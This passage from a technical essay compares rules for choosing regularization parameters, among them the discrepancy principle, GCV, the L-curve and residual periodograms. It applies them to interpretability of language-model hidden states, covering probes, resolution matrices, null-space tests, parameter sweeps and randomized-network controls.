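where the tolerance factor τ is a fixed number above 1. If the data vector itself is no longer than τδ, the rule returns zero, because the data could be nothing but noise.

For truncation in the three-component example, the misfit is the length of the vector of discarded data coefficients. It is 0.45 for k = 1, 0.03 for k = 2 and 0 for k = 3. With τ = 2 the limit is 0.04, so the rule keeps two components and sets the third to zero. With τ = 1.1 the limit is 0.022, so the rule keeps all three, and the third comes out at 3, the largest of the three. Neither factor is unreasonable, and the noise level is exactly right in both cases. With ridge, the two factors give λ = 0.0135 and λ = 0.00028, the first about fifty times the second. Chung, Español and Nguyen (2014) warn of this sensitivity, even when the noise estimate is very accurate, in *Optimal Regularization Parameters for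 General-Form Tikhonov Regularization*.

A misfit can also be too small. Rust and O'Leary, in *Residual periodograms for choosing regularization parameters for ill-posed problems*, rescale m measurements so that each error has variance 1. The squared misfit of the true solution then averages m, with a standard deviation of √(2m). In a test problem with 300 measurements, the true solution's squared misfit should be about 300, give or take 24. The naive solution's was 43, so a researcher could tell, without knowing the true solution, that the naive one had fit most of the noise.

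The discrepancy principle requires an estimate of the noise level, which is seldom known well in practice, as *A new regularization method for linear exponentially ill-posed problems* (2019) notes. It also assumes that A can approximate any data vector arbitrarily closely. If A cannot approximate part of y, that part stays in the misfit at every λ, and the misfit may never fall to τδ.

The balancing principle, which Kirisits and colleagues list among the a posteriori rules and which goes back to Oleg Lepski, uses δ differently. It compares solutions with one another and doesn't look at the misfit. For ridge, an error of length δ can move the solution by at most δ/(2√λ), since no data coefficient is multiplied by more than 1/(2√λ). The procedure is:

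1. Compute the solutions for a list of λ values, from small to large.
2. Accept a value of λ if its solution lies within 4 × δ/(2√λ′) of the solution for every smaller λ′ on the list.
3. Use the largest accepted value.

Two solutions that differ by less than this limit may differ only because of noise, but a bigger difference means the stronger penalty has started to remove signal. The factor of 4 allows for a noise error and an equally large approximation error in each of the two solutions. This allowance is generous, so the rule can over-smooth.

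### Generalized cross-validation

Heuristic rules try to do without δ. The idea of generalized cross-validation (GCV), which Rust and O'Leary credit to Grace Wahba, is to leave out one measurement, predict it from the others, and choose the λ that predicts best on average. GCV approximates the result without refitting anything:

score = training error / (1 − df/n)²

The training error is the mean squared error over the n measurements, and df is the effective number of parameters, the sum of the filter factors. Chung and colleagues give an equivalent formula that differs only by a constant factor. Suppose n = 100. A fit with an error of 0.20 and 10 effective parameters has a GCV score of 0.20/0.9² = 0.247. A fit with an error of 0.10 and 50 effective parameters has a score of 0.10/0.5² = 0.40. GCV selects the first fit because its score is lower, although its training error is twice as large.

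We can check the formula on real hidden states with the birth-year probes. Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of their 8,000 prompts and used least squares to fit 4,096 weights to the other 6,400, with a training loss of 0.05. The formula predicts a held-out loss of 0.05/0.36² = 0.39, and they measured 0.38.

The GCV score is often so flat that its minimum is hard to locate. In the three-component example, the score varies by less than half a percent between λ = 0 and λ = 0.0018, while the third component falls from 3 to 0.16. Correlated noise is a worse problem. Hansen reports that GCV consistently produced far too weak a penalty when the noise was correlated. If neighboring measurements have similar errors, a solution that fits the noise in one also predicts the noise in the next, which lowers its GCV score.

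### The L-curve

A researcher can plot the length of the solution against the misfit for each λ, with both on logarithmic scales. The curve often looks like an L. Along the steep part, λ is too small, and lowering it further makes the solution much longer while hardly improving the fit. Along the flat part, λ is too large, and raising it worsens the fit without shortening the solution much. The L-curve criterion selects the λ at the corner, which Hansen defines as the point of greatest curvature. This method can be used without knowing the noise level, and it handles correlated noise better than GCV does.

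The L-curve method fails when the true solution lies almost entirely in the first few singular directions. In one of Hansen's examples, the best setting used about 4 components, but the corner of the curve used 10. In terms of λ as defined here, the chosen penalty was more than a million times too weak. Components 5 to 10 were mostly noise, but they were too small to increase the solution's norm visibly, so the curve had not yet turned upward. The corner can also drift toward over-smoothing as a problem grows, though this drift was mild in Hansen's simulations with up to 100,000 unknowns, where λ was off by a factor of about 4 at most.

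Hansen and O'Leary (1993), in *The Use of the L-Curve in the Regularization of Discrete Ill-Posed Problems*, show that the right measure of a solution's size for the vertical axis depends on the form of regularization. For ridge, it is the solution's ordinary length, because that is what ridge penalizes.

A simpler heuristic, the quasi-optimality principle, tries a list of λ values and picks the one where successive solutions differ least. The list needs sensible limits. Once λ is far below the smallest squared singular value, the solution stops changing because it has reached the naive one, so the rule would pick a λ that barely regularizes.

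### Testing whether the leftovers look like noise

The discrepancy principle checks only the size of the misfit. Rust and O'Leary also check its pattern. If a solution has extracted all the signal and none of the noise, what remains should look like white noise. They treat the residual y − Ax as a time series, take its Fourier transform, and square the magnitudes to get the periodogram z, which shows how much of the residual varies slowly and how much varies quickly. The normalized cumulative periodogram is the running total

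c_k = (z₀ + … + z_k) / (z₀ + … + z_last)

White noise has equal power at all frequencies on average, so c should rise in a nearly straight line from 0 to 1. A standard statistical test gives a 95 percent band around that line. Leftover signal usually varies slowly, which pushes c above the band at low frequencies.

Testing whether the residual is white noise works only if the measurements have a meaningful order, such as along a time or energy axis. Shuffling the residual's entries scrambles any slow wave in it, so the leftover signal passes as white noise.

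In the test problem with 300 measurements, the L-curve solution had a squared misfit of 177 and only 48 percent of its cumulative periodogram inside the band. The GCV solution had a squared misfit of 214 and 62 percent inside the band. Rust and O'Leary tried values of λ by hand and found a narrow range that passed every check. Solutions in that range had about two thirds of the GCV solution's error and a fourteenth of the L-curve solution's.

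### How the rules compare

In the three-component example with ridge, the rules choose these values:

| Rule | λ | Third component (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy principle, τ = 1.1 | 0.00028 | 0.80 |
| GCV | about 0.001 | 0.27 |
| L-curve corner | about 0.0015 | 0.19 |
| Discrepancy principle, τ = 2 | 0.0135 | 0.02 |
| Balancing principle, powers of ten | 0.1 | 0.003 |

All the rules rank the first component above the third, so they avoid the naive solution's worst mistake. Their results differ completely on whether the third component matters. Three data values are too few to compare the rules fairly, but no rule could reliably do well when the exact data violate the Picard condition.

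Rust and O'Leary ran a larger comparison on six standard test problems, with 100 samples of random noise for each. They counted a solution as a success if it was within 20 percent of the truth. One of the rules in the table comes from *Exploiting residual information in the parameter choice for discrete ill-posed problems* (Kilmer, Hansen and Kjeldsen, 2006).

| Rule | Success with ridge | Success with truncation |
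|---|---|---|
| Periodogram, Kilmer and colleagues | 99% | 88% |
| Periodogram, Rust and O'Leary | 97% | 91% |
| GCV | 83% | 83% |
| Discrepancy principle | 70% | 66% |
| L-curve | 68% | 46% |

The periodogram rules test for white noise, and the noise here was white by construction, so the table probably overstates how well they work. The averages also hide large differences between problems. With ridge, the L-curve succeeded 4 times in 100 on one problem and 88 times on another. Hansen's earlier experiments had found the L-curve more robust than GCV, which occasionally failed, so the ranking seems to depend heavily on the test problem. A parameter-choice rule also can't make up for a penalty that is wrong for the kind of solution sought. Rust and O'Leary left out two further problems, both with discontinuous solutions, because no value of λ or k succeeded on them.

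### An optimal cutoff for noisy matrices

Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, answer a related question about truncation. Suppose a researcher observes a matrix Y that is the sum of an unknown matrix X of low rank, meaning that it has only a few nonzero singular values, and white noise with standard deviation s in every entry. Which singular values of Y should the researcher keep to get as close as possible to X? For a large n-by-n matrix, the best cutoff is

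(4/√3) × √n × s ≈ 2.31 √n s

If s is unknown, the cutoff is 2.858 times the median singular value of Y. Other coefficients apply to matrices that aren't square.

People often look for an elbow in the sorted singular values. The elbow sits near the largest value that noise alone produces, about 2√n s, but the optimal cutoff is higher. Gavish and Donoho give an example with n = 100 and √n s = 1, in which X has singular values 2.5 and 1.7. Noise inflates a true value x to about x + 1/x, so they appear in Y as roughly 2.9 and 2.29. The optimal cutoff, 2.31, drops the second value, although it reflects real signal and stands out from the noise. Its singular directions are so inaccurate that including them would add more error than leaving them out. Even when the true rank k is known, truncating there has five thirds the error of this rule in the worst case.

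The white-noise assumption is restrictive because errors in neighboring rows or columns are often correlated. *ScreeNOT* (Donoho, Gavish and Romanov, 2020) extends the result to noise with unknown correlations. It assumes that as the matrix grows, the singular values of the noise converge to a distribution with a finite upper limit. In large samples, its cutoff typically gives the smallest error of any cutoff on the same data.

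### Bakushinskii's theorem

A heuristic rule chooses the parameter without using the noise level. In 1985 Anatoly Bakushinskii proved that if the pseudoinverse is discontinuous, no such rule can make the solution converge to the true one for every possible error as the noise shrinks to zero. Mathematicians call this worst-case result the Bakushinskii veto.

*Regularization of Inverse Problems* gives a short proof that a method can't converge if its rule uses only the data vector y and arbitrarily small errors can change the naive solution sharply. If some solution could have produced y exactly, y might be free of noise, so a convergent method must return the naive solution for y. Because the rule uses only y, the method must return the same answer when y is a noisy version of slightly different data. The method therefore matches the naive solution on all data that some solution could have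 produced exactly, so small errors can change its answer just as sharply, and it doesn't converge.

Heuristic rules nevertheless often work, sometimes better than rules that use the noise level. One reason is that computers solve finite problems, where the pseudoinverse is continuous and the theorem doesn't apply. But as the 2020 text notes, such rules then necessarily depend on the dimension, and they can still fail. For example, a common formula for the L-curve criterion minimizes the product of the solution's length and the misfit. In the three-component example, the naive solution has no misfit, so the product is zero at λ = 0 and the formula selects the naive solution. Kirisits and colleagues add that a finite problem usually approximates an infinite one, and that solving it helps only if we know how much the finite version leaves out. This objection matters little for language models,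 because their hidden states are already finite lists of numbers.

The more important reason is that the worst case requires an unusual error that looks like data from a real solution. Random errors are rough, so they are easy to tell apart from the smooth data a blurring instrument produces. Kindermann (2011), in *Convergence Analysis of Minimization-Based Noise Level-Free Parameter Choice Rules*, proves that several heuristic rules converge if the noise meets a condition that rules out such errors. *Heuristic Parameter Choice Rules for Tikhonov Regularisation with Weakly Bounded Noise* (2018) finds that such conditions hold very often, even for noise too irregular for the usual theory.

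### Which rule suits which reading

To set their regularization parameters, interpretability researchers have used a fixed percentage (Cancedda), validation accuracy (Gao and colleagues), known encodings (Zhang and McCoy), and interventions (Emneby and colleagues). Whether a classical rule would have worked better in any of these cases depends on what the rule assumes about noise.

A model's hidden states have almost no measurement error, and many labels are exact too. If δ counts only these errors, it is close to zero, and the discrepancy principle gives nearly the least-squares solution. For the birth-year probes, the least-squares direction had no useful effect on the output. The ridge probe that worked best had a prediction loss of 0.25 on a target with variance 1. The discrepancy principle would have selected that probe only if the researchers had treated about a quarter of the variance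 in birth years as noise, and nothing in the data justifies that figure.

Errors in a reading come mostly from other content in the hidden state, which often lies in the same strong directions as the content of interest. If a researcher decomposes a hidden state into token vectors, the unrelated content is also a sum of token vectors. This is close to the worst case in Bakushinskii's theorem, an error that looks like a real solution. The usual justification for heuristic rules, that noise is rough and signal is smooth, is therefore weakest for hidden states.

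The classical theory best fits the recovery of a hidden state from output probabilities, because the equation is almost exact and most of the error comes from rounding, whose size is known. If a provider reports log probabilities to four decimal places and a researcher uses 4,700 log ratios, roughly what the method of Nazir and colleagues would need for GPT-3.5 Turbo, each ratio is off by at most 0.0001. The error norm δ is then at most 0.0001 × √4,700, or about 0.007. The discrepancy principle can use that figure directly, and a Picard plot would show whether the signal in any direction falls below it.

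A Picard plot also suits linear probes, because the noise level can be estimated from the correlations expected by chance. The relevant data coefficient, divided by the length of the centered target, is the correlation between the target and the hidden states' coordinate along one principal direction. With 8,000 independent examples, an unrelated direction has a correlation of about 1/√8,000, or 0.011. Directions with correlations near that level have no visible relation to the target. Emneby and colleagues made nearly the same check on their birth-year covariances. The plot can identify only relations that are due to chance. In their small transformer, the quiet directions carried real information that the model didn't use, and no amount of data would have reduced those directions' correlations to the noise level.

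Cross-validation has the same limitation, so it suits claims about decoding. Claims about what the model uses call for choosing λ by intervention. Even for decoding, the GCV formula assumes independent examples, and tokens from the same text are not independent. A left-out token is easy to predict when its neighbors remain in the training set, so GCV favors too weak a penalty. Ordinary cross-validation that holds out whole texts avoids this problem.

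When a researcher knows the right answer for some examples, the noise level matters much less. Chung and colleagues choose the λ that minimizes the average error over a set of examples with known solutions, and they note that one could minimize the median or the largest error instead. Kirisits and colleagues cite a guarantee that, under some technical assumptions, the error from having only N examples shrinks in proportion to 1/N and grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate values, so trying many values adds little error. The examples must resemble the cases where the researcher will use the chosen λ. Zhang and McCoy's search against known encodings is a rule of this type, and it seems a better choice for inverting a fitted encoder than any of the heuristic rules.

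The L-curve is harder to justify for hidden states because it relies on short solutions being good ones. Excessive length is a reliable sign of amplified noise when restoring a blurred photograph, but it has no such meaning for token coefficients. In the example with tea, milk and chai, the shortest way to write the vector for "tea" mixed all three tokens, which is a worse description than "tea" alone. A researcher who wants few concepts should plot the number of concepts instead of the length. The familiar plot of a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error against L0 does this, but finding a corner in it wouldn't be enough to choose the parameter, since merged concepts can score better on the curve than the correct ones.

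A periodogram is meaningful only for ordered data, so it can be used across the tokens of a text but not across the coordinates of a hidden state. If a probe predicts something at every token of a long text, such as the distance to the end of a sentence, a periodogram of its errors along the text would reveal a slow pattern that the probe misses. These errors will rarely be white noise, because neighboring tokens share so much content, so the periodogram is more useful for spotting a problem than for choosing λ.

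Optimal singular-value cutoffs suit weight matrices poorly, because they assume a low-rank matrix with white noise added, and a trained unembedding doesn't fit that description. When the noise level is unknown, the cutoff is always more than 1.4 times the median singular value, so it removes at least half of all directions. In Xu's experiments on the unembedding, removing just a fifth of the directions by singular value raised the loss more than removing a random fifth. The cutoffs are better suited to a table of average hidden states for thousands of words, like the one behind the template lens, because each row has a sampling error that shrinks with the number of passages. Those errors are correlated across coordinates, so the version by Donoho and colleagues would be the one to try. If the researcher needs the inverse of a covariance matrix instead, shrinkage formulas are a more direct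 solution.

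## Testing whether a finding depends on the parameter

A parameter-choice rule gives a researcher one value of k or λ, and further tests can show which findings depend on it. Several of these tests come from seismology, where researchers map the Earth's interior from earthquake waves and can't dig deep enough to check the map.

### The resolution matrix

Suppose the data are y = Ax + e, where x is the true answer and e is the error. Truncation and ridge both multiply the data by a regularized inverse B, so the reported answer is

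By = BAx + Be

The product R = BA is the resolution matrix. Each row of R gives the mixture of true components in one reported component. If a method recovered everything, R would be the identity. Minkoff (1996), in *A computationally feasible approximate resolution matrix for seismic inverse problems*, credits George Backus and Freeman Gilbert with defining resolution in 1968.

Along the singular directions, R is diagonal and its entries are the filter factors. For the three-component example, with singular values 1, 0.5 and 0.01, they are:

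| Setting | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive solution | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Truncation, k = 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

Truncation sets the third component of the reading to 0 whatever its true value. At λ = 0.01, true values of 0, 1 and 10 would give readings of 0, 0.01 and 0.1 before any error. If the third component is missing from either reading, that is therefore not evidence about the model.

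A good resolution matrix doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because R leaves out the error term Be. The naive solution has perfect resolution, yet it gave 3 for a component whose true value was 1. Zaroli (2016), in *Global seismic tomography using Backus–Gilbert inversion*, therefore pairs R with the covariance of the solution, which measures the expected size of Be. R also changes with the penalty, so it describes only the setting used to compute it.

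In other coordinates, R mixes components. For the vocabulary of tea (1, 0), milk (0, 1) and chai (2, 1), the pseudoinverse gives:

| | One true unit of tea | One true unit of milk | One true unit of chai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported tea | ⅓ | −⅓ | ⅓ |
| Reported milk | −⅓ | ⅚ | ⅙ |
| Reported chai | ⅓ | ⅙ | ⅚ |

The teaching text *Resolution analysis* explains that each column shows how one true unit spreads over the whole answer. The first column is the shortest description of the "tea" vector from earlier. In the first row, tea and chai both have ⅓, so a reported tea coefficient of ⅓ could come from either.

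The diagonal entries add up to 2, the number of dimensions. At the sizes given for GPT-3.5 Turbo, they would add up to at most about 4,600 over 100,277 tokens, an average below 0.05. Low resolution doesn't always prevent a correct reading, though. Zhang and McCoy's inverse recovered 4,096 numbers from 256 with an average resolution of at most 0.06, but it usually found the right token because it only had to choose from a short list.

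Backus and Gilbert themselves estimated averages of the components rather than individual components. Zaroli points out that some of these averages are unique even when the components are not. For example, every exact mixture of tea, milk and chai has the same total for milk plus chai, because that total must equal the hidden state's second coordinate. A researcher can report that total without any extra rule.

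This approach still requires the researcher to choose a setting, because narrower averages are more sensitive to error. The UC San Diego course notes *A brief look at resolution analysis* fix an acceptable error, such as 0.5 percent, and adjust the width of the average to match it. Tokens also lack the natural order of depths in the Earth, where it makes sense to average neighbors, so a researcher would first have to define sensible groups, such as all the spellings of one word.

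### Null-space tests

In *Nullspace shuttles*, Deal and Nolet (1996) altered seismic images only in ways that didn't conflict with the data. De Wit, Trampert and van der Hilst (2012) turned this idea into a test in *Toward quantifying uncertainty in travel time tomography using the null-space shuttle*. They recommend trusting a structure only if its sign stays the same in every model the data permit. The regions of fast waves in the lower mantle, which many seismologists interpret as sunken tectonic plates, passed this test. The slow regions under Hawaii, Iceland and Africa were robust to varying degrees.

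The same test can be applied to the three-component example. If the researcher knows that the error's length is at most 0.02, the exact value of the last data entry lies between 0.01 and 0.05, so the third component lies between 1 and 5. The first lies between 0.98 and 1.02. The third component is therefore positive and at least about as large as the first, although truncation set it to zero. With an error limit of 0.04, the third component could be anywhere from −1 to 7, so even its sign would be uncertain.

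The data do not constrain the coefficients along an exact null direction. We can add any multiple of (−2, −1, 1) to the tea, milk and chai coefficients without changing the hidden state, so each coefficient can have either sign. If we forbid negative coefficients, the only description of the "tea" vector is tea alone, but that answer depends on the constraint.

With a language model, a researcher can also change the hidden state itself. Adding a component that a linear method discards cannot change the reading, so if the model's output changes, the reading has left out something the model uses. Kuleshova and colleagues' dark shuffle came close to this test. It moved components that barely affect the logits, and Qwen then relied much less on the supplied text.

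Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for ways to change a steering vector without changing its effect on the model's text. If the effect is roughly linear, adding anything that the later layers map to zero gives a different steering vector with the same effect. They took steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness, in two models and added a random perpendicular unit vector to each. The trait scores changed by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, below their cutoff of 0.2 for a negligible effect. When they tried 50 random directions per trait, three of the ten averages exceeded the cutoff.

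A random perpendicular vector isn't necessarily in the null space, so this shows only that most directions matter little. A small difference in effect can also mean that neither vector did much. For sentiment in Llama, two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 had nearly the same effect. If one had strongly raised the sentiment score, the other would probably have lowered it. The test therefore needs an unsteered baseline.

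### Synthetic recovery

In synthetic recovery, the researcher invents a true answer, computes the data it would produce, adds realistic error, and runs the method at the chosen setting. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran toy experiments of this kind with sparse autoencoders. Because they knew the true concepts, they could see that the autoencoders mixed them when L0 was low.

The result depends heavily on what the researcher plants. Truncation to two components recovers a planted (1, 0.9, 0) exactly but returns zero for a planted (0, 0, 1). Seismologists often plant a checkerboard of fast and slow regions, and Zaroli notes that large studies often analyze resolution only with this test, despite its drawbacks. It is safer to plant several answers, including one that would contradict the finding.

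Realistic error in the test data is just as important. Zhang and McCoy's early inverse worked on the encoder's own output but failed on real hidden states. For a probe, a researcher could add a known direction to the real hidden states of half the texts and check whether the probe finds it at the chosen λ.

In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) used simulations to compare scores for how well a neuron in an image network matches a concept. They fixed the true relation between the neuron and the concept, drew 1,000 random datasets, and measured the error in each score. Accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron and concept agree, needed the fewest images to become precise.

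Their simulation of a rare concept also shows why a precise estimate isn't enough. The neuron is active on 5 percent of images and the concept appears in 0.1 percent, so the true accuracy is 95.08 percent. A concept that never appeared would score 95.00 percent. The score is easy to estimate but almost useless for judging whether the concept fits, even though the neuron responds to 90 percent of the images that contain it.

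### A sweep in which the penalty did not matter

A sweep repeats the analysis over a range of settings. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) provides a reassuring example. Tabular foundation models use the labeled rows of a table to predict the labels of the other rows, without any training on that table. In one such model, TabPFNv2, a logistic probe could barely predict the labels from the hidden states up to layer 8, but did much better at layer 9.

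To check whether the penalty had produced this jump, they refitted the probes with five values of C, the inverse of the penalty's strength. They did this for 45 datasets, 13 positions in the network and five random seeds, for a total of 14,625 fits. The table shows average accuracy.

| Layer | C = 0.01 | C = 0.1 | C = 1 | C = 10 | C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.483 | 0.481 | 0.480 | 0.477 | 0.460 |
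| 9 | 0.804 | 0.778 | 0.771 | 0.773 | 0.772 |
| 10 | 0.802 | 0.795 | 0.790 | 0.788 | 0.784 |
| Jump from 8 to 9 | 0.321 | 0.297 | 0.291 | 0.296 | 0.312 |

The penalty varies by a factor of 10,000, but the jump is always about 0.3. At any one layer, changing the penalty moves the accuracy by at most 0.05. The claim that the labels become linearly readable at layer 9 therefore doesn't depend on the choice of penalty. Biloš and colleagues also found evidence that this layer is important. When they replaced its attention pattern with a uniform one, the model's own accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49.

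Other claims from the same table would be less secure. Layer 10 has the highest accuracy at four settings, but layer 9 is slightly ahead at the strongest penalty, so the claim that the labels are most readable at layer 10 depends on C. The sweep also measured only accuracy, and the probes' directions may have changed a good deal, as they did for birth years in Llama-2-7B.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found much less agreement in circuit discovery, which looks for a small set of connections that accounts for a behavior. Mahale studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" with the right name. The study varied seven choices, including how to disable a connection and how to score the result, and took every option from a published implementation.

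Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of its location and size. Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73 percent of the time. The most common statement (41 percent) placed the behavior mainly in early layers, and the next (28 percent) placed it mainly in late layers. Holding the scoring metric constant, the most influential choice, reduced disagreement only to 59 percent.

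### Reporting a sweep without picking a winner

A researcher who has run a sweep can easily report the most favorable setting and leave out the rest. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes the general problem, known as the garden of forking paths. A p-value can be invalid even if the researcher ran only one test, if they chose that test after seeing the data. One remedy from psychology is multiverse analysis, which repeats the analysis under every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results.

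Mahale's study is a good model for this. Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. The paper also reports the combinations that failed, which matters because the failure rate ranged from under 1 percent to 78 percent depending on the scoring metric. As a result, over half of the surviving circuits came from one of the four metrics.

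Pooling the results reversed one comparison. Overall, statements disagreed more often for discovered circuits than for random circuits of matching sizes (73 against 68 percent), but among circuits of equal size, they disagreed less often for the discovered ones (27 against 42 percent).

Mahale calculates no p-value across the combinations, because a grid that a researcher designs isn't a random sample. Saying that "the finding holds at 90 percent of settings" also means little for λ, because the researcher can change the percentage by adding values at one end of the range. Reporting where the finding changes is more useful. In the three-component example, that is λ ≈ 0.0002, where the largest component changes. *IPMAN* (2026) notes that scholars tend to prefer interpreting a multiverse through its specifications rather than its estimates, and argues that current plots make this difficult.

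For a probe or an inverse, the researcher should write down in advance the finding and a range of λ that runs from below the smallest squared singular value that matters to above the largest. The plot should show accuracy and the quantity that the finding concerns, such as a token's rank or the effect of an intervention. It should also mark the λ that the parameter-choice rule selected and show the result at that λ on data not used in the selection.

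A sweep over λ varies only one choice among many. *ForkSCOPE* cites a study in which many teams analyzed the same question, and the choices the organizers could identify explained only 2.6 percent of the variance in the results.

### Randomized networks

A finding can hold at every λ without reflecting anything the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the whole analysis again on copies of the network with random weights. If m of B random copies score at least as high as the real network, the p-value is

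p = (1 + m) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper tried this on BERT with 1,000 sentences from film reviews and 100 copies of the model with random weights. Probes for sentiment did far better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. BERT may still have information about sentiment. Random weights also give different words different vectors, so a probe on a random copy can probably learn which words are common in favorable reviews. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only at the middle layers.

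What a comparison with a randomized model tests depends on which parts are randomized. To isolate what the trained layers contribute to place coordinates in Pythia-160M, the paper kept the trained token embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in the coordinates. With random layers, this fell to about 38 percent by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the last layers.

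The paper also suggests a control that takes less compute, a random rotation of the hidden states. This can't serve as a control for a ridge probe's accuracy unless the researcher standardizes each coordinate. Without that step, the fitted weights rotate along with the hidden states and every prediction stays the same, because a rotation preserves lengths and angles. The control is better suited to a lens, which applies a fixed matrix.

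A researcher who reports the best score from 100 penalties also has to take the best of 100 for each random copy. The highest of many scores tends to be high by chance, so the comparison is fair only if both results have that advantage.

### When a penalty removes the right explanation

Neither a good penalty nor a random network can resolve every ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of what it calls non-identifiability, where several explanations fit equally well. An input X is 0 or 1, two units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit alone reproduces the output perfectly. A penalty on the number of units doesn't determine which one to pick, because they play identical roles.

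The penalty also rules out the correct explanation, which contains both units. If a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, but an explanation with only B predicts 0. An explanation with only A fails in the same way when the researcher sets B to 1. Only the explanation with both units correctly predicts the result of every intervention, so more interventions can resolve an ambiguity that a preference for simplicity makes worse.

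### World properties and word associations

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, shows that even a well-chosen penalty can leave much undecided about what a probe's success means. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had found that linear probes could predict places' coordinates and historical figures' years of death from Llama-2's hidden states, and they took this as evidence of a model of the world. Barenholtz asked whether simple word associations could predict these properties as well.

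The comparison used static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words it tends to appear with. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name, then fitted ridge probes to these averages and to the hidden states of two language models. The penalty λ was chosen separately for each representation by generalized cross-validation, from the same 29 values, so that none was tested with a penalty suited to another. The table shows R², the share of variance explained on held-out items.

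| Predictor | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Average for the true country or century | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The language models are clearly better than the word vectors. But the last row shows that a predictor given only the country a place is in, or the century a person died in, can score even higher. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true latitude and 0.23 with the true longitude.

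Part of the gap also comes from identifying which place or person a name refers to. Barenholtz tried static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which supply that information. On the items these vectors covered, they matched Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on year of death. Llama-2 remained ahead on places, with a median error of 758 kilometers, compared with 2,448 for the article vectors.

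When Barenholtz held out a whole continent at a time, every representation did worse than predicting the average of the held-out coordinates. The procedure had chosen λ by predicting places on continents already in the training data, so λ wasn't tuned for this harder test. A different λ might do somewhat better, but the result is a reason not to treat the original probe as a map.

Barenholtz's results show that good decoding can't establish that a language model has a world model, because word associations support much of the same decoding. Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack world models. Whether the models use the probes' directions is a separate question.

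### A checklist with costs

The table starts with the tests that need the least compute. Most can reuse stored hidden states. For ridge, one singular value decomposition is enough for any number of penalties, because only the filter factors change. Even large probing studies can take little compute. Biloš and colleagues needed only about 2 GPU-hours to run their models on 49 datasets with ten seeds and fit probes at every layer.

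| Test | What to check | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution matrix | Whether the setting could have revealed the component in question | One decomposition, which truncation requires anyway |
| Sweep | The setting at which the finding changes | Very little for ridge, but a new training run per setting for a sparse autoencoder |
| Static word vectors | Whether word associations give the same result | One extra fit, with no access to the model |
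| Synthetic recovery | Whether the method recovers planted answers, including one that contradicts the finding | One extra fit or inversion per planted answer |
| Null-space test | Whether the output changes when the reading stays the same | One run of the model per altered hidden state |
| Randomized networks | Whether the real network beats random copies under the same analysis | The full analysis on at least 20 copies |
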